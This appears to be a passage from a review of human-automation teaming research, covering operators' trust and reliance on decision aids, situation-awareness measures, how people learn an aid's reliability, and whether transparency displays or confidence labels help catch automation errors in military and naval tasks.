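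Real participants can do worse than operator A. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had students steer a ship clear of another vessel with help from an aid named Caskade. In the second of two experiments, with 56 students, 24 of Caskade's 32 recommendations to turn were correct. Participants accepted 75.3 percent of the correct ones and 56.6 percent of the wrong ones. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.5, compared with between 1.6 and 2 for the averages in the vehicle task. They also imply that participants chose correctly about 67 percent of the time, whereas accepting every recommendation to turn would have been correct 75 percent of the time. Patton writes that operators often bring a team's accuracy below that of the automation alone, because they reject correct advice.

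Counting right decisions treats every mistake as equally bad, which few commanders would accept. Suppose that accepting wrong advice does four times as much harm as rejecting good advice, as it might when the advice is to fire on an aircraft. An operator who blindly accepts all 20 of the machine's errors then causes 80 units of harm. Operator A, who accepts 12 errors and overrules eight good recommendations, causes 56. A would be well worth having, despite adding nothing to the machine's accuracy.

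The count also depends on how the researchers define an error. Caskade's advice counted as wrong when turning the other way would have scored better on a mixture of safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation. Participants who followed the wrong advice passed the other ship at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels, while those who rejected it passed at about 21 pixels. If the main goal were to avoid a collision, following the wrong advice might have been the better choice.

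### Testing situation awareness

Researchers also test situation awareness by asking operators questions that have right answers, because operators' decisions don't show whether they understood the situation. An operator may reject bad advice by luck, or accept good advice without knowing why it was good.

In the best-known method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers pause the task to question the operator. In a submarine simulation, the screen might go blank without warning, and the operator would then answer questions about where the nearest contact was, whether it was closing, and which contact would be nearest in five minutes. Researchers score the answers against the true situation and then restart the task.

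In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task keeps running and the displays stay visible while researchers ask the operator one question at a time, usually after the operator signals that they are ready. They record how long the answer takes as well as whether it is correct, because an operator with a good grasp of the situation should already know the answer or know where to find it.

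Pausing the simulation breaks the operator's train of thought, and the questions may hint at what to watch after the restart. Pausing also makes the measure depend on memory, so an operator who knows where to look up a contact's speed gets no credit without remembering the number. SPAM avoids the pause but gives the operator another task. Operators can also put off a question until things are quiet, as the expert submariners may have done. Researchers then learn least about the busiest moments, when situation awareness is most at risk.

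*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods using 14 systematic reviews, which covered at least 477 studies. One criterion is sensitivity, which here means the share of studies in which a method detected a difference that theory predicted, and is unrelated to d′. SAGAT detected such differences in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and in 94 percent of the 64 that used it as intended. SPAM did so in 64 percent. Six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload. None of 11 found such harm from SAGAT, although other reviews concluded that pauses can affect performance.

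Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as the current best practice. Much of the evidence comes from reviews by Mica Endsley, who developed SAGAT, so it is less independent than it appears from the number of studies. The sensitivity figures are also valid only if the predicted differences were real. If a new display didn't help anyone, a method that found no improvement would be correct but would count as insensitive.

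Asking operators to rate their own situation awareness is easier and doesn't interrupt the task, but most studies find no significant correlation between these ratings and SAGAT or SPAM results, since operators can't report missing a contact they never noticed. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload instead, and people who did well on the task may rate their awareness highly regardless of what they knew.

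### How closely do trust and reliance match?

Many papers measure trust by reliance, which makes sense only if the two go together. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) tested this by combining the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis. They use "dependence" to mean reliance in general, and they found that people who trusted automation more did not necessarily rely on it more.

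In an earlier version of the analysis, in Patton's dissertation, the average correlation between trust and reliance was 0.15, weighted by the number of participants. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Trust therefore accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in reliance (0.15 squared). The 25 correlations in the analysis ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from an experiment with six people, which also produced a correlation of −0.16.

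The average correlation is low partly for reasons that have little to do with trust. If everyone in an experiment uses the same machine with the same reliability, their trust may not vary much, which weakens any correlation. A single questionnaire at the end is also a noisy measure. The work itself contributes too, through factors such as time pressure and operators' confidence in their own judgment.

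Pharmer and colleagues found a closer match between trust and acceptance of advice, which in their study came from a system called Caskade. The correlation was 0.45 in the first experiment. In the second, it was 0.59 among participants who saw Caskade's confidence in its advice and 0.67 among those who didn't. They describe these correlations as relatively low because trust left more than half of the variation unexplained, but 0.67 is not weak. Their questionnaire also asked participants whether they had followed the advice, which measures reliance. If the trust score included that answer, the correlations would be too high.

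The meta-analysis also covered experiments that varied the machine's reliability. Higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance, so a survey taken after a machine is improved could overstate how much more its users rely on it. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues also distinguish trust and reliance from the trustworthiness of the machine itself. Trust ratings and reliance can both rise without the machine becoming more trustworthy.

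### Eye movements and other body signals

Researchers can use sensors to take measurements throughout a task without asking the operator anything. The simplest approach assumes that people look less at a machine they trust. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* supports this assumption, reporting a negative correlation between trust and attention across three experiments.

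Patton found an average correlation of −0.14 between trust and monitoring, but one of the experiments measured monitoring by clicks to get more information instead of eye movements. Without that experiment, the average was −0.31, though it came from only three correlations, in experiments with 35 and 6 people.

People also look away from a machine when they are busy. In an experiment by Zhang and Yang that Patton describes, participants spent less time looking at the automated task as their workload rose, but their trust didn't change. Heart rate has a similar problem because it responds to workload and stress. Eye tracking is also a limited measure of situation awareness because it records where operators look but not how they interpret what they see.

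Combining many signals might avoid some of these problems. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, tried this with 12 people who supervised a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. The system presented two classifications every 30 seconds. Participants could open the images and agree or disagree with the classifications, or leave them unchecked while choosing new areas for the satellites to photograph. The system was right 67 percent of the time in some sessions and 84 percent in others, and the researchers did not tell participants these figures.

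Every 45 seconds the task paused, and participants moved a slider to show how much they trusted the system. Over four sessions on different days, this produced 2,304 ratings. During the task, sensors recorded participants' heart activity, breathing, sweating, eye movements, and the electrical activity and blood oxygen in their brains. The researchers turned these recordings into hundreds of numerical features and added button clicks and answers to background questionnaires, for a total of 680 features. They then used a statistical procedure to select the most useful features for a linear model of trust.

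To test the model, the researchers held back one of the six trials in each session, fitted the model to the other five, and predicted the trust ratings in the missing trial. They did this ten times with different random choices. They measured accuracy as

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors ÷ sum of squared differences from the average rating).

The model scored 0.64 on average, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Its typical error was about 0.13 on a slider from 0 to 1. Its predictions followed many of the rises and falls in a person's trust from one rating to the next.

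The body signals do not fully account for how well the model predicted the ratings. Some participants gave high or low ratings throughout, and the model had been trained on other trials from the same person, on the same day, with the same system. Personality questionnaires also helped distinguish the 12 participants. The possible predictors even included participants' own ratings, after each trial, of how much they had relied on the system, which would not be available while an operator was still working.

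Rindfuss and colleagues say the next step is to test the model on people whose data was not used to train it. Until the model works for new people, anyone using the method would first need about two hours of task data from each operator, with a trust rating every 45 seconds.

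## Do operators learn how reliable the machine is?

Operators learn how reliable a machine is by working with it, but they learn slowly and give too much weight to its latest answer. In real operations, a machine's exact reliability may be unknown and can change without warning when the weather worsens, a sensor fails or an enemy attacks the software.

### The vessel-classification task

Researchers can follow this learning closely by asking people to estimate the machine's reliability after each answer it gives. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) did this with a ship-classification task. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the estimates from that work and from an earlier experiment with the same task.

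The participant sees a chart of the seabed on which small white circles mark the contacts. For each contact, the participant:

1. classifies it as one of six types, such as a cargo vessel, using a set of rules;
2. rates their confidence in that answer;
3. sees the machine's classification and accepts or rejects it;
4. finds out the right answer;
5. moves a slider to show how likely the machine's next classification is to be correct, from 0 to 100 percent.

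Participants answer before they see the advice, so the researchers know what each person would have said without it. The slider resets to 50 percent each time so that participants can't repeat their last estimate by leaving it in place.

Altogether, 260 undergraduates took part in three experiments. Strickland and colleagues left out 20 who didn't seem to be making real estimates, for example because they gave long runs of 50 percent. The machine's reliability changed without warning in seven of the eight groups.

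| Experiment | Group | How often the machine was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 90% for 40 contacts, then 75% for 80 |
| 1 | Low | 60% for 40 contacts, then 75% for 80 |
| 2 | Start-high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 contacts each |
| 2 | Start-low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 contacts each |
| 2 | Constant | 75% for 160 contacts |
| 3 | Large drop | 90% for 40 contacts, 30% for 40, then 90% for 80 |
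| 3 | Medium drop | The same, with a drop to 50% |
| 3 | Small drop | The same, with a drop to 70% |

In the third experiment, the researchers told participants at the start that the machine had been right 90 percent of the time. Participants in the other two experiments started without a figure.

On average, participants' estimates moved towards the machine's true reliability but lagged behind it and didn't fully reach it. Participants who had worked with the machine while it was unreliable kept giving it lower estimates after it recovered.

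Estimates of the machine's reliability were also much lower straight after a mistake than straight after a correct answer. A dissertation from another laboratory, *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (2006), had already linked recent errors to lower estimates and lower trust. It also found that older adults adjusted their behaviour to the automation, but more slowly.

In the vessel task, lowering the estimate after a mistake was the wrong response. Each block of contacts had a fixed number of errors, so every mistake left fewer to come. In a block of eight contacts with two errors, a machine that gets the first contact wrong will be right on six of the other seven (86 percent), while one that gets the first contact right will be right on only five (71 percent). Outside the laboratory, failures often come in runs, because a broken sensor stays broken until someone fixes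 it. In those cases, reacting strongly to a recent mistake makes sense.

### How do people update their estimates?

Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to each participant's estimates. One of the simplest, the delta rule, moves the estimate part of the way towards each new result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 when the machine is right and 0 when it is wrong, and α is the learning rate. Someone with a learning rate of 0.1 who thinks the machine is 80 percent reliable would raise that estimate to 82 percent after a correct answer and lower it to 72 percent after a mistake.

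The delta rule did reasonably well, but a single learning rate couldn't match everything the participants did. A rate high enough to reproduce their sharp reactions to the latest answer was a bad fit for the slower changes over the session.

A version called the two-kernel delta rule solves this with two estimates, one that changes slowly and one that changes fast. The person normally reports the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, because the machine's reliability has then probably changed.

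The example below uses a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 30 percentage points, which are close to the average values for the start-high group. The person first thinks the machine is 75 percent reliable.

| Machine's answer | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 75% | 75% | 0 | 75% |
| Wrong | 73% | 49% | 24 | 73% |
| Wrong | 71% | 32% | 39 | 32% |
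| Right | 71% | 56% | 16 | 71% |

One mistake barely changes the reported estimate, but a second in a row cuts it to 32 percent. A single correct answer then brings it back to 71 percent.

The slow rate also helps explain why estimates lagged. At a rate of 0.03, each new result leaves 97 percent of the old estimate in place. After 40 contacts, the length of a phase in the second experiment, about 30 percent of the starting estimate remains (0.97 to the power of 40). The machine's reliability then changes again before the person's estimate has caught up.

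An earlier model by Wang and colleagues assumes that the machine has one fixed reliability and that people weigh every past result equally. It fitted few participants because most of them reacted much more to recent results than it allows. Suppose a machine has been right 95 times in 100 and then, after a cyberattack, gets ten answers in a row wrong. Someone who weighed all 110 results equally would still think it was 86 percent reliable, while someone with a learning rate of 0.35 would lower an estimate of 95 percent to about 26 percent after only three mistakes.

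The other models make quite different assumptions:

- **Sampling one memory:** the person recalls a single past result, usually a recent one, and judges by that.
- **Latest or average:** the person judges either by the latest result or by the average of all of them.
- **Contingent sampling:** the person thinks back to earlier times when the machine produced the same short sequence of right and wrong answers, and judges by what came next.
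- **"If it ain't broke, don't fix it":** the person keeps the same estimate until the evidence against it is strong enough, then jumps to a new one.
- **No updating:** the person never learns anything. This is a baseline for the other models to beat.

Strickland and colleagues compared the models with a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-kernel rule had the best total score in seven of the eight groups. In the start-low group it came second to sampling one memory, but only because of one participant with an unusual pattern of answers. Contingent sampling did very badly. The machine was slightly more likely to be right after a mistake, so someone who remembered what usually came next would have had no reason to lower their estimate after one.

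Participants differed widely, which the group totals don't show. For 83 percent of participants, one of the models fit clearly better than the rest, but among these the two-kernel rule fit best for only 17 to 48 percent, depending on the group. The "if it ain't broke" model fit best for 37 percent in the start-high group. In the small-drop group, a model with no updating fit best for 47 percent. Some of them may not have been trying, but sticking to an estimate wasn't necessarily foolish in that group, because someone who believed the researchers' figure of 90 percent and never changed it would have been right for 120 of the 160 contacts.

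The vessel task made learning easier in some ways than real work would, because participants had no other job to do and found out the right answer every time. A busy operator might stop tracking the machine's reliability and rely on an old estimate.

The machine's errors in the vessel task were also unrelated to the ship it was classifying. Real errors often follow a pattern, in which case knowing the overall reliability may not help much. The ship-recognition aid in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, which failed in fog but not in clear weather, was right on half of its 96 images. It was right on 67 percent of near ships and 33 percent of distant ones. A participant who had learned the overall figure of 50 percent would not have known when to accept the advice. Participants needed to learn where the aid failed,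 and models that track a single percentage can't describe that kind of learning.

### When do people accept the advice?

People's confidence in their own judgment also affects whether they accept advice. Hutchinson and colleagues found that participants were more likely to accept the machine's classification when they rated its reliability above their confidence in their own. An operator can therefore estimate the machine's reliability correctly and still reject good advice. For example, an operator who is right 65 percent of the time but feels 80 percent sure will tend to overrule a machine that is right 75 percent of the time.

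After a period of low reliability, participants' estimates of the machine's reliability became a worse predictor of whether they would accept its advice. Strickland and colleagues modelled only the estimates, so their analysis can't show whether participants and the machine together classified more ships correctly than either would have alone.

Strickland and other colleagues have modeled the decision itself. In their evidence-accumulation model, evidence for each possible answer builds up over time, and the person gives the first answer to reach a threshold. Both the information on the display and the machine's advice affect this process. For example, the display may suggest that a contact is a warship while the machine labels it a merchant ship. "Warship" can still reach its threshold first if the evidence on the display is strong, but the advice may change the answer if that evidence is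 weak.

This model accurately described both how often people were right and how long they took. Strickland and colleagues suggest combining it with a model of learning, in which someone who had come to see the machine as reliable would build up evidence for its answer faster. The combined model, which they leave to future research, might predict when an operator is about to accept bad advice.

Operators may reject a good machine altogether after seeing it make mistakes. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) addressed the problem that operators often rely too much on some aids and too little on others. According to the summary in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015), Dzindolet's group found that people who had never used an aid expected it to be good, which led to misuse when it was worse than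 their own judgement. Once they had worked with it, they trusted it less and tended to reject its advice, even when it was more accurate than they were.

This disuse disappeared when participants got continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own. One likely reason is that people remember the machine's mistakes but don't keep count of their own. Participants in the vessel task saw whether they and the machine had been right about each contact, but they didn't see a running score.

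Some errors reduce operators' trust more than others. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* cites an experiment by Madhavan and colleagues in which an aid made errors on targets that were easy to spot. Participants trusted and used the aid less, even on the difficult targets, where it was perfect and they needed it most.

### Choosing targets with an imperfect aid

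Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman used a simulated engagement task in *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (2007). Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues used the task again with 100 young adults in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (2012). Their results allow a comparison of the person, the machine and the two together.

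The participant sees a map with three enemy units, three friendly battalions, six friendly artillery units and a headquarters, and has ten seconds to choose which enemy to attack and with which unit. Only artillery can attack, and only an enemy within 20 kilometres. The closest artillery-enemy pair takes priority, and if two pairs are equally close, the participant chooses the unit nearest to headquarters. The aid recommends a pair such as "E2-A3", meaning the third artillery unit should attack the second enemy. The participant can click a button to see the distances behind the recommendation before accepting or rejecting it.

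Participants made 50 decisions without an aid, then 50 with an aid that was always right, then 200 with an aid that was right 80 percent of the time. The researchers told them only that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable.

| Aid | Machine alone | Person alone | Person with machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 83% | 94% |
| Right 80% of the time | 80% | 83% | 89% |

With the perfect aid, people lowered the score by six points. With the imperfect aid, the person and machine together did better than either alone. Participants made the right choice in about 91 percent of cases when the advice was right and 81 percent when it was wrong. In the vehicle task, participants caught only 72 to 73 percent of the wrong recommendations. Perhaps errors were easier to catch in the engagement task because its rules are simple and the map shows nearly everything that matters.

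The pair may have outperformed the person alone partly because of practice, since everyone worked alone first and with the imperfect aid last. But practice can't explain all of the participants' contribution, because the machine would have scored 80 percent by itself.

People noticed when the aid became less reliable. They almost never checked the perfect aid's recommendations, and they trusted the imperfect one less. Those who checked more also tended to report less trust, with a correlation of −0.64, much stronger than the average link between trust and reliance that Patton found across experiments.

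### Do genes affect who catches the errors?

Parasuraman and colleagues mainly wanted to know why some people are better at catching errors. They looked at the DBH gene, which affects how much of the brain chemical dopamine turns into another, norepinephrine. From 795 people whose DNA they had tested, they chose 50 with variants linked to low activity of the gene's enzyme and 50 with variants linked to high activity.

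The two groups were about as accurate as each other when they worked alone, and also when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the low-activity group chose correctly 86.5 percent of the time and the high-activity group 75.4 percent. The low-activity group also checked wrong recommendations more than twice as often.

Neither group often checked recommendations that were correct. Participants couldn't know which advice was wrong before they looked into it, so those who clicked the button must often have already noticed something odd on the map. The groups may therefore differ in how well they read the map under time pressure, rather than in how willing they were to question a machine.

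When the advice was wrong, the high-activity group scored about seven points lower than when working alone, while the low-activity group, half of the participants, scored nearly three points higher. Wrong advice is unlikely to have helped them, so the gain probably came from practice or from the distances the button displayed.

There are good reasons to doubt the genetic finding. Parasuraman and colleagues call their sample fairly small and say others need to replicate the result, preferably with more people. They also compared two genetic extremes, which makes a difference look larger than it would in the general population. Group membership accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in accuracy on wrong advice, while large genetic studies usually find that a single common variant explains less than 1 percent of the variation in complex behaviour. Findings of this kind have a poor record.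 Parasuraman and colleagues note that COMT, another dopamine gene previously linked to memory and planning, showed weak and inconsistent effects when others combined the evidence.

The researchers suspect that the DBH gene works through working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, but they had no working memory scores for these participants. They suggest that such findings might one day help select operators. Testing candidates on the task itself seems a more direct way to find operators who catch errors.

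### Trained operators and tired ones

Most of the participants so far were students, but *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested 36 active-duty military personnel formally trained to search for undersea threats. They stayed awake for more than 24 hours and searched sonar images of the seafloor four times, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., about 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. In three sessions, an automated aid drew a dashed circle around possible targets, and participants accepted or rejected each one. They worked without the aid in one of the first two sessions, while they were still alert.

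The aid made almost no difference. Alert participants found 79.4 percent of the main targets with it and 78.7 percent without it. Their false alarm rates were also similar, at 82.1 and 80.2 percent. These rates depend on an unusual way of scoring, in which a rock that a participant rightly ignored didn't count as a correct rejection. Someone who correctly labelled five other objects and wrongly marked 20 rocks would therefore get a false alarm rate of 80 percent, even if they had rightly ignored thousands of other rocks.

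Participants accepted 21 to 27 percent of the aid's false cues and rejected 17 to 22 percent of its correct ones. The researchers kept the aid's accuracy secret for security reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether participants and the aid together did better than the aid alone.

Trust in the aid fell from 3.4 to 2.9 on a seven-point scale by the last session, although the aid was no less reliable and participants used it in much the same way. The researchers mostly blame tiredness. But participants were always most tired in the last session, when they had also seen more of the aid's mistakes, so they may have lost trust because of those mistakes, as Dzindolet's participants did. Participants also became more confident in their own false alarms. This matters because the navy uses real operators' confidence ratings to help decide what to send to deal with a suspected threat.

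The number of targets participants found didn't drop overnight, but the aid may not be the reason. No participant worked without it while tired, and trained operators in an earlier study had kept up their performance through a night without an aid.

In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), Wilson, Long and colleagues tested whether US Army drone operators would trust a reliable aid more than an unreliable one. Twenty-two operators each spent an hour in the Army's drone simulator looking for an important target in a busy civilian area. Meanwhile, a new system alerted them to possible enemy armoured vehicles, and they had to check whether each vehicle was really there. Ten percent of the alerts were false for half of the operators, and 30 percent for the other half.

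Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups, but experienced operators may still be able to tell a good system from a bad one. If the system gave ten alerts in the hour, the groups would have differed by only two false alarms. Wilson and colleagues had also planned for 34 participants and expected a large effect, but the pandemic disrupted recruitment and the effect was very small. They measured trust and use of the system, so their results don't show whether it helped operators find more vehicles.

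Answers to two individual questions did differ. Operators with the better system were more likely to say that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when unsure. With so many questions and so few people, two differences could easily arise by chance.

The same caution applies to Wilson and colleagues' finding about fatigue, because they divided 22 people by both system and level of tiredness, leaving an average of fewer than four in each group. The operators came to the laboratory after a duty day of more than 12 hours, and the most tired showed the biggest difference in trust between the good system and the bad one. This might mean that tired people pay more attention to whether a machine is worth the effort of checking.

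Judging these results requires knowing how well people do alone. Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, measured this before adding any machine. Their 35 participants, mostly students, watched 30 vessels on a map for 12 minutes at a time and classified each one by counting its suspicious features, such as a tracking signal that was switched off. Vessels with up to two suspicious features were friendly, those with three or four were uncertain, and those with five or more were suspect. The features changed twice during each session, so participants had to keep checking.

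Participants classified about 81 percent of the vessels correctly. The figure for people in general may be slightly lower, because Schulze and colleagues left out four participants with unusually low scores. When participants were wrong, they usually chose a less threatening class. They recognised at least 95 percent of the friendly vessels but only 60 to 75 percent of the suspect ones. An aid that matched their overall accuracy could still be useful if it identified the suspect vessels they missed.

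Schulze and colleagues plan to add an AI system called Cognitive Shadow, which learns from people's decisions and estimates how reliable its advice is in each situation. If those estimates are accurate, operators won't have to work out the system's reliability from its mistakes. But the researchers plan to train the system on the participants' decisions, and the participants tended to underrate threats. Unless the researchers correct for this, the system may learn to miss the same suspect vessels.

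## Does showing the machine's reasoning help people catch its mistakes?

Showing the machine's reasoning mostly does not help people catch its mistakes. In the largest series of experiments, people who could see the reasoning accepted more of the machine's good advice but were no better at rejecting its bad advice. Designers had hoped for both improvements. They call a display transparent when it shows the automation's goal, the reasons for its recommendation and the predicted result.

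### The three levels of transparency

The usual guide to designing such displays comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model with three levels, known as SAT. They borrowed the levels from a theory of situation awareness and applied them to the machine:

- **Level 1** covers its current state, goals and proposed action.
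- **Level 2** covers its reasons, including the constraints it took into account.
- **Level 3** covers what it expects to happen, how likely success is and how uncertain the prediction is.

In the University of Western Australia's vehicle task, the levels correspond to parts of the screen. The table below uses the invented mission from earlier, in which the Recommender wrongly proposes a drone instead of a boat because it did not account for a thunderstorm on the drone's route.

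| Level | What the display adds | What the operator sees in this mission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The proposed vehicle, and a table with bigger rows for more important capabilities | The drone as Plan A, with big rows for time and discoverability |
| 2 | Which vehicle the Recommender thinks is better on each capability, and its final scores | The drone marked "better" on time, with a score of 20 against the boat's 28 |
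| 3 | Which environmental factors it counted, and how much each one changed the score | A fog symbol above the boat's discoverability bar, but no storm symbol above the drone's time bar |

The Western Australian researchers assign the last row to Level 3 because it shows the predicted effects of the environment. It could just as well count as reasoning, which is Level 2. In Chen and colleagues' own example, a control station for several vehicles, Level 3 included the time needed to finish and the chance of success. Two experiments described as tests of Level 3 may therefore use quite different displays.

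Chen and colleagues thought an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not all three levels. They also warned that more information could mean more work. They expected that seeing an unreliable machine's reasoning would make people trust it less, so transparency would not always raise trust. They wanted operators to accept the machine's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

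### The first tests

Early results were encouraging. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people defended a base with air, land and sea vehicles. For each mission, a program recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions, one with Level 1 information, one with Levels 1 and 2, and one with all three levels. In three missions of each block, the first choice was wrong because the program lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent.

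As the display became more transparent, participants accepted more of the correct plans and rejected more of the wrong ones. Their trust rose, and neither their workload nor their response times increased. Chen's group had hoped for this result, though each person judged only nine wrong recommendations in all.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used a similar base-defence task in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*. Participants again chose the right plan more often with a more transparent display, but they took longer to respond. In a related paper, *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found that adding information about uncertainty did not raise trust further.

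In 2021, Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues reported the opposite result from an Australian experiment. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people with a more transparent display agreed with the automation more, rejected less of its wrong advice and were worse overall at telling good advice from bad.

### The Western Australian experiments

A series of larger experiments has since used the vehicle task. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 193 people each used one of two displays, with a Recommender that was either 65 or 90 percent reliable. Both displays showed the Recommender's final scores, but only the fuller one showed which factors the Recommender had counted.

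The fuller display made the work quicker and easier. Correct decisions took an average of 13.5 seconds with it and 18 with the other display, and the average workload ratings were 53 and 58 out of 100. The fuller display also prevented a kind of disuse seen with the less complete one, where people were much worse at accepting good advice when the Recommender was only 65 percent reliable. Reliability made no clear difference with the fuller display, presumably because people could judge each recommendation by its reasons instead of by the machine's record.

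People with the fuller display rejected 76 percent of wrong recommendations when the Recommender was 65 percent reliable, but only 65 percent when it was 90 percent reliable. With the more reliable Recommender, people who had the less complete display did about as well, rejecting 67 percent. These figures are rough because the more reliable Recommender gave at most 12 wrong recommendations in 120 missions, so each miss lowered a person's score by at least eight points. There was also no statistically significant difference between the displays in how reliability affected rejections.

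The 2024 experiment with 131 students gives a more precise answer, because each person judged 25 wrong recommendations with each display. The Recommender was 75 percent reliable. These are the averages for the 64 students who saw no note about its confidence:

| | Plainer display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
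| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Over a hundred missions, the fuller display would add nearly five correct decisions. About 4.5 would come from accepting good advice and only 0.25 from rejecting bad advice, so the display did almost nothing for a commander who wants a human in the loop mainly to stop the machine's errors.

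### Is more agreement a bad thing?

It may seem odd that people became better at telling good advice from bad but did not reject more of the bad. The reason is that they also became more willing to agree. The formulas for d′ and c can separate the two changes:

| | d′ | c | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainer display | 1.79 | −0.23 | 87% | 75% |
| Fuller display, if bias had not changed | 2.18 | −0.23 | 91% | 81% |
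| Fuller display, with the actual bias | 2.18 | −0.40 | 93% | 75% |

These percentages differ slightly from the observed ones because averages of d′ and c don't convert exactly into average rates, but the pattern is clear. With their earlier level of bias, participants would have caught about six more wrong recommendations in every hundred. Instead, they agreed more often, which cancelled this gain and produced more hits.

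The word "bias" makes this sound like a mistake, but whether it is one depends on what errors cost. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, the best response bias is

best c = ln[(share of advice that is wrong × cost of accepting it) ÷ (share that is right × cost of rejecting it)] ÷ d′

If both kinds of error are equally serious, the best c for an aid that is 75 percent reliable and a person with a d′ of 2.18 is about −0.50. Participants averaged −0.40 with the fuller display, so they were still slightly too sceptical, but agreeing with the aid more often had brought them closer to the best value.

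If accepting wrong advice does four times as much harm as rejecting good advice, the best c becomes about +0.13. Participants should then have leaned towards rejecting the Recommender's advice, but the fuller display moved them towards accepting it. The display would still have reduced the total harm in a hundred missions from about 39 units to 34, because participants accepted many more good recommendations. It is worth having in either case, but it is a poor safeguard where one accepted error could kill someone.

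### Why confidence labels made no difference

A machine could also warn people when its confidence is low. In the 2024 experiment, 67 of the 131 students saw the note that described the Recommender as "highly confident" (90 percent) or "somewhat confident" (60 percent). The researchers expected "somewhat confident" to prompt people to check the fuller display for mistakes.

| Label | Correct recommendations per 100 missions | Wrong recommendations per 100 missions | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
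|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 45 | 5 | 91% | 64% |
| Somewhat confident | 30 | 20 | 87% | 74% |

Students used the labels. When the Recommender was only somewhat confident, they decided more slowly, found the work harder and agreed less, so they rejected more good advice as well as more wrong advice. Their ability to tell the two apart was about the same under both labels, and the fuller display did not change this. Students with labels made the right choice in about 85% of missions, compared with about 84% for those without.

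One reason is that the two labels were equally common, so extra caution under one label offset extra agreement under the other. Another is that even advice that is right 60 percent of the time is better than a coin toss, so someone who knew only the label should have accepted the advice in both cases. The label could improve decisions only by prompting people to check the advice better, and there is no sign that it did.

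*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* compares its findings with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which got a better result with a more informative signal. Their aid advised pilots about ice on the aircraft, and it was right 89 percent of the time when its confidence was high and 25 percent when it was low. Pilots who saw its confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. Many rejected all low-confidence advice, which was a good rule on average but meant rejecting the quarter that was correct.

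In the ship-steering task used by Pharmer and colleagues, the aid's confidence ratings differed by only about ten points between hard and easy problems, while its accuracy differed by about forty. The aid, Caskade, gave ratings of 65 to 69 percent on hard problems, where it was wrong 41 percent of the time, and 75 to 80 percent on easy ones, where it was never wrong. Students who saw the ratings accepted 61 percent of wrong recommendations, and those who did not see them accepted 51 percent, a gap that could easily be chance. The experiment is weak evidence against confidence ratings in general, since better-calibrated ratings might have worked.

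### Letting operators choose the display

People might make better use of an explanation they had asked for. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea, which they call adaptable transparency, in two experiments with a Recommender that was 80 percent reliable. Each participant used the plainer display, the fuller display, and a version that let them choose between the two for each mission.

In the first experiment, 73 participants chose the fuller display on 39 percent of missions. In the second, 88 participants chose it on 43 percent. Individual choices varied widely. Across both experiments, 33 people never asked for the fuller display and 16 asked for it every time. Asking for it added no delay or screen clutter, because the researchers dropped those drawbacks after people in a pilot study were reluctant to use the display.

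In the first experiment, participants wanted more information on missions they had rated as harder (5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others). But being able to choose made them no more accurate than having either display all the time, and in the first experiment it also raised their workload.

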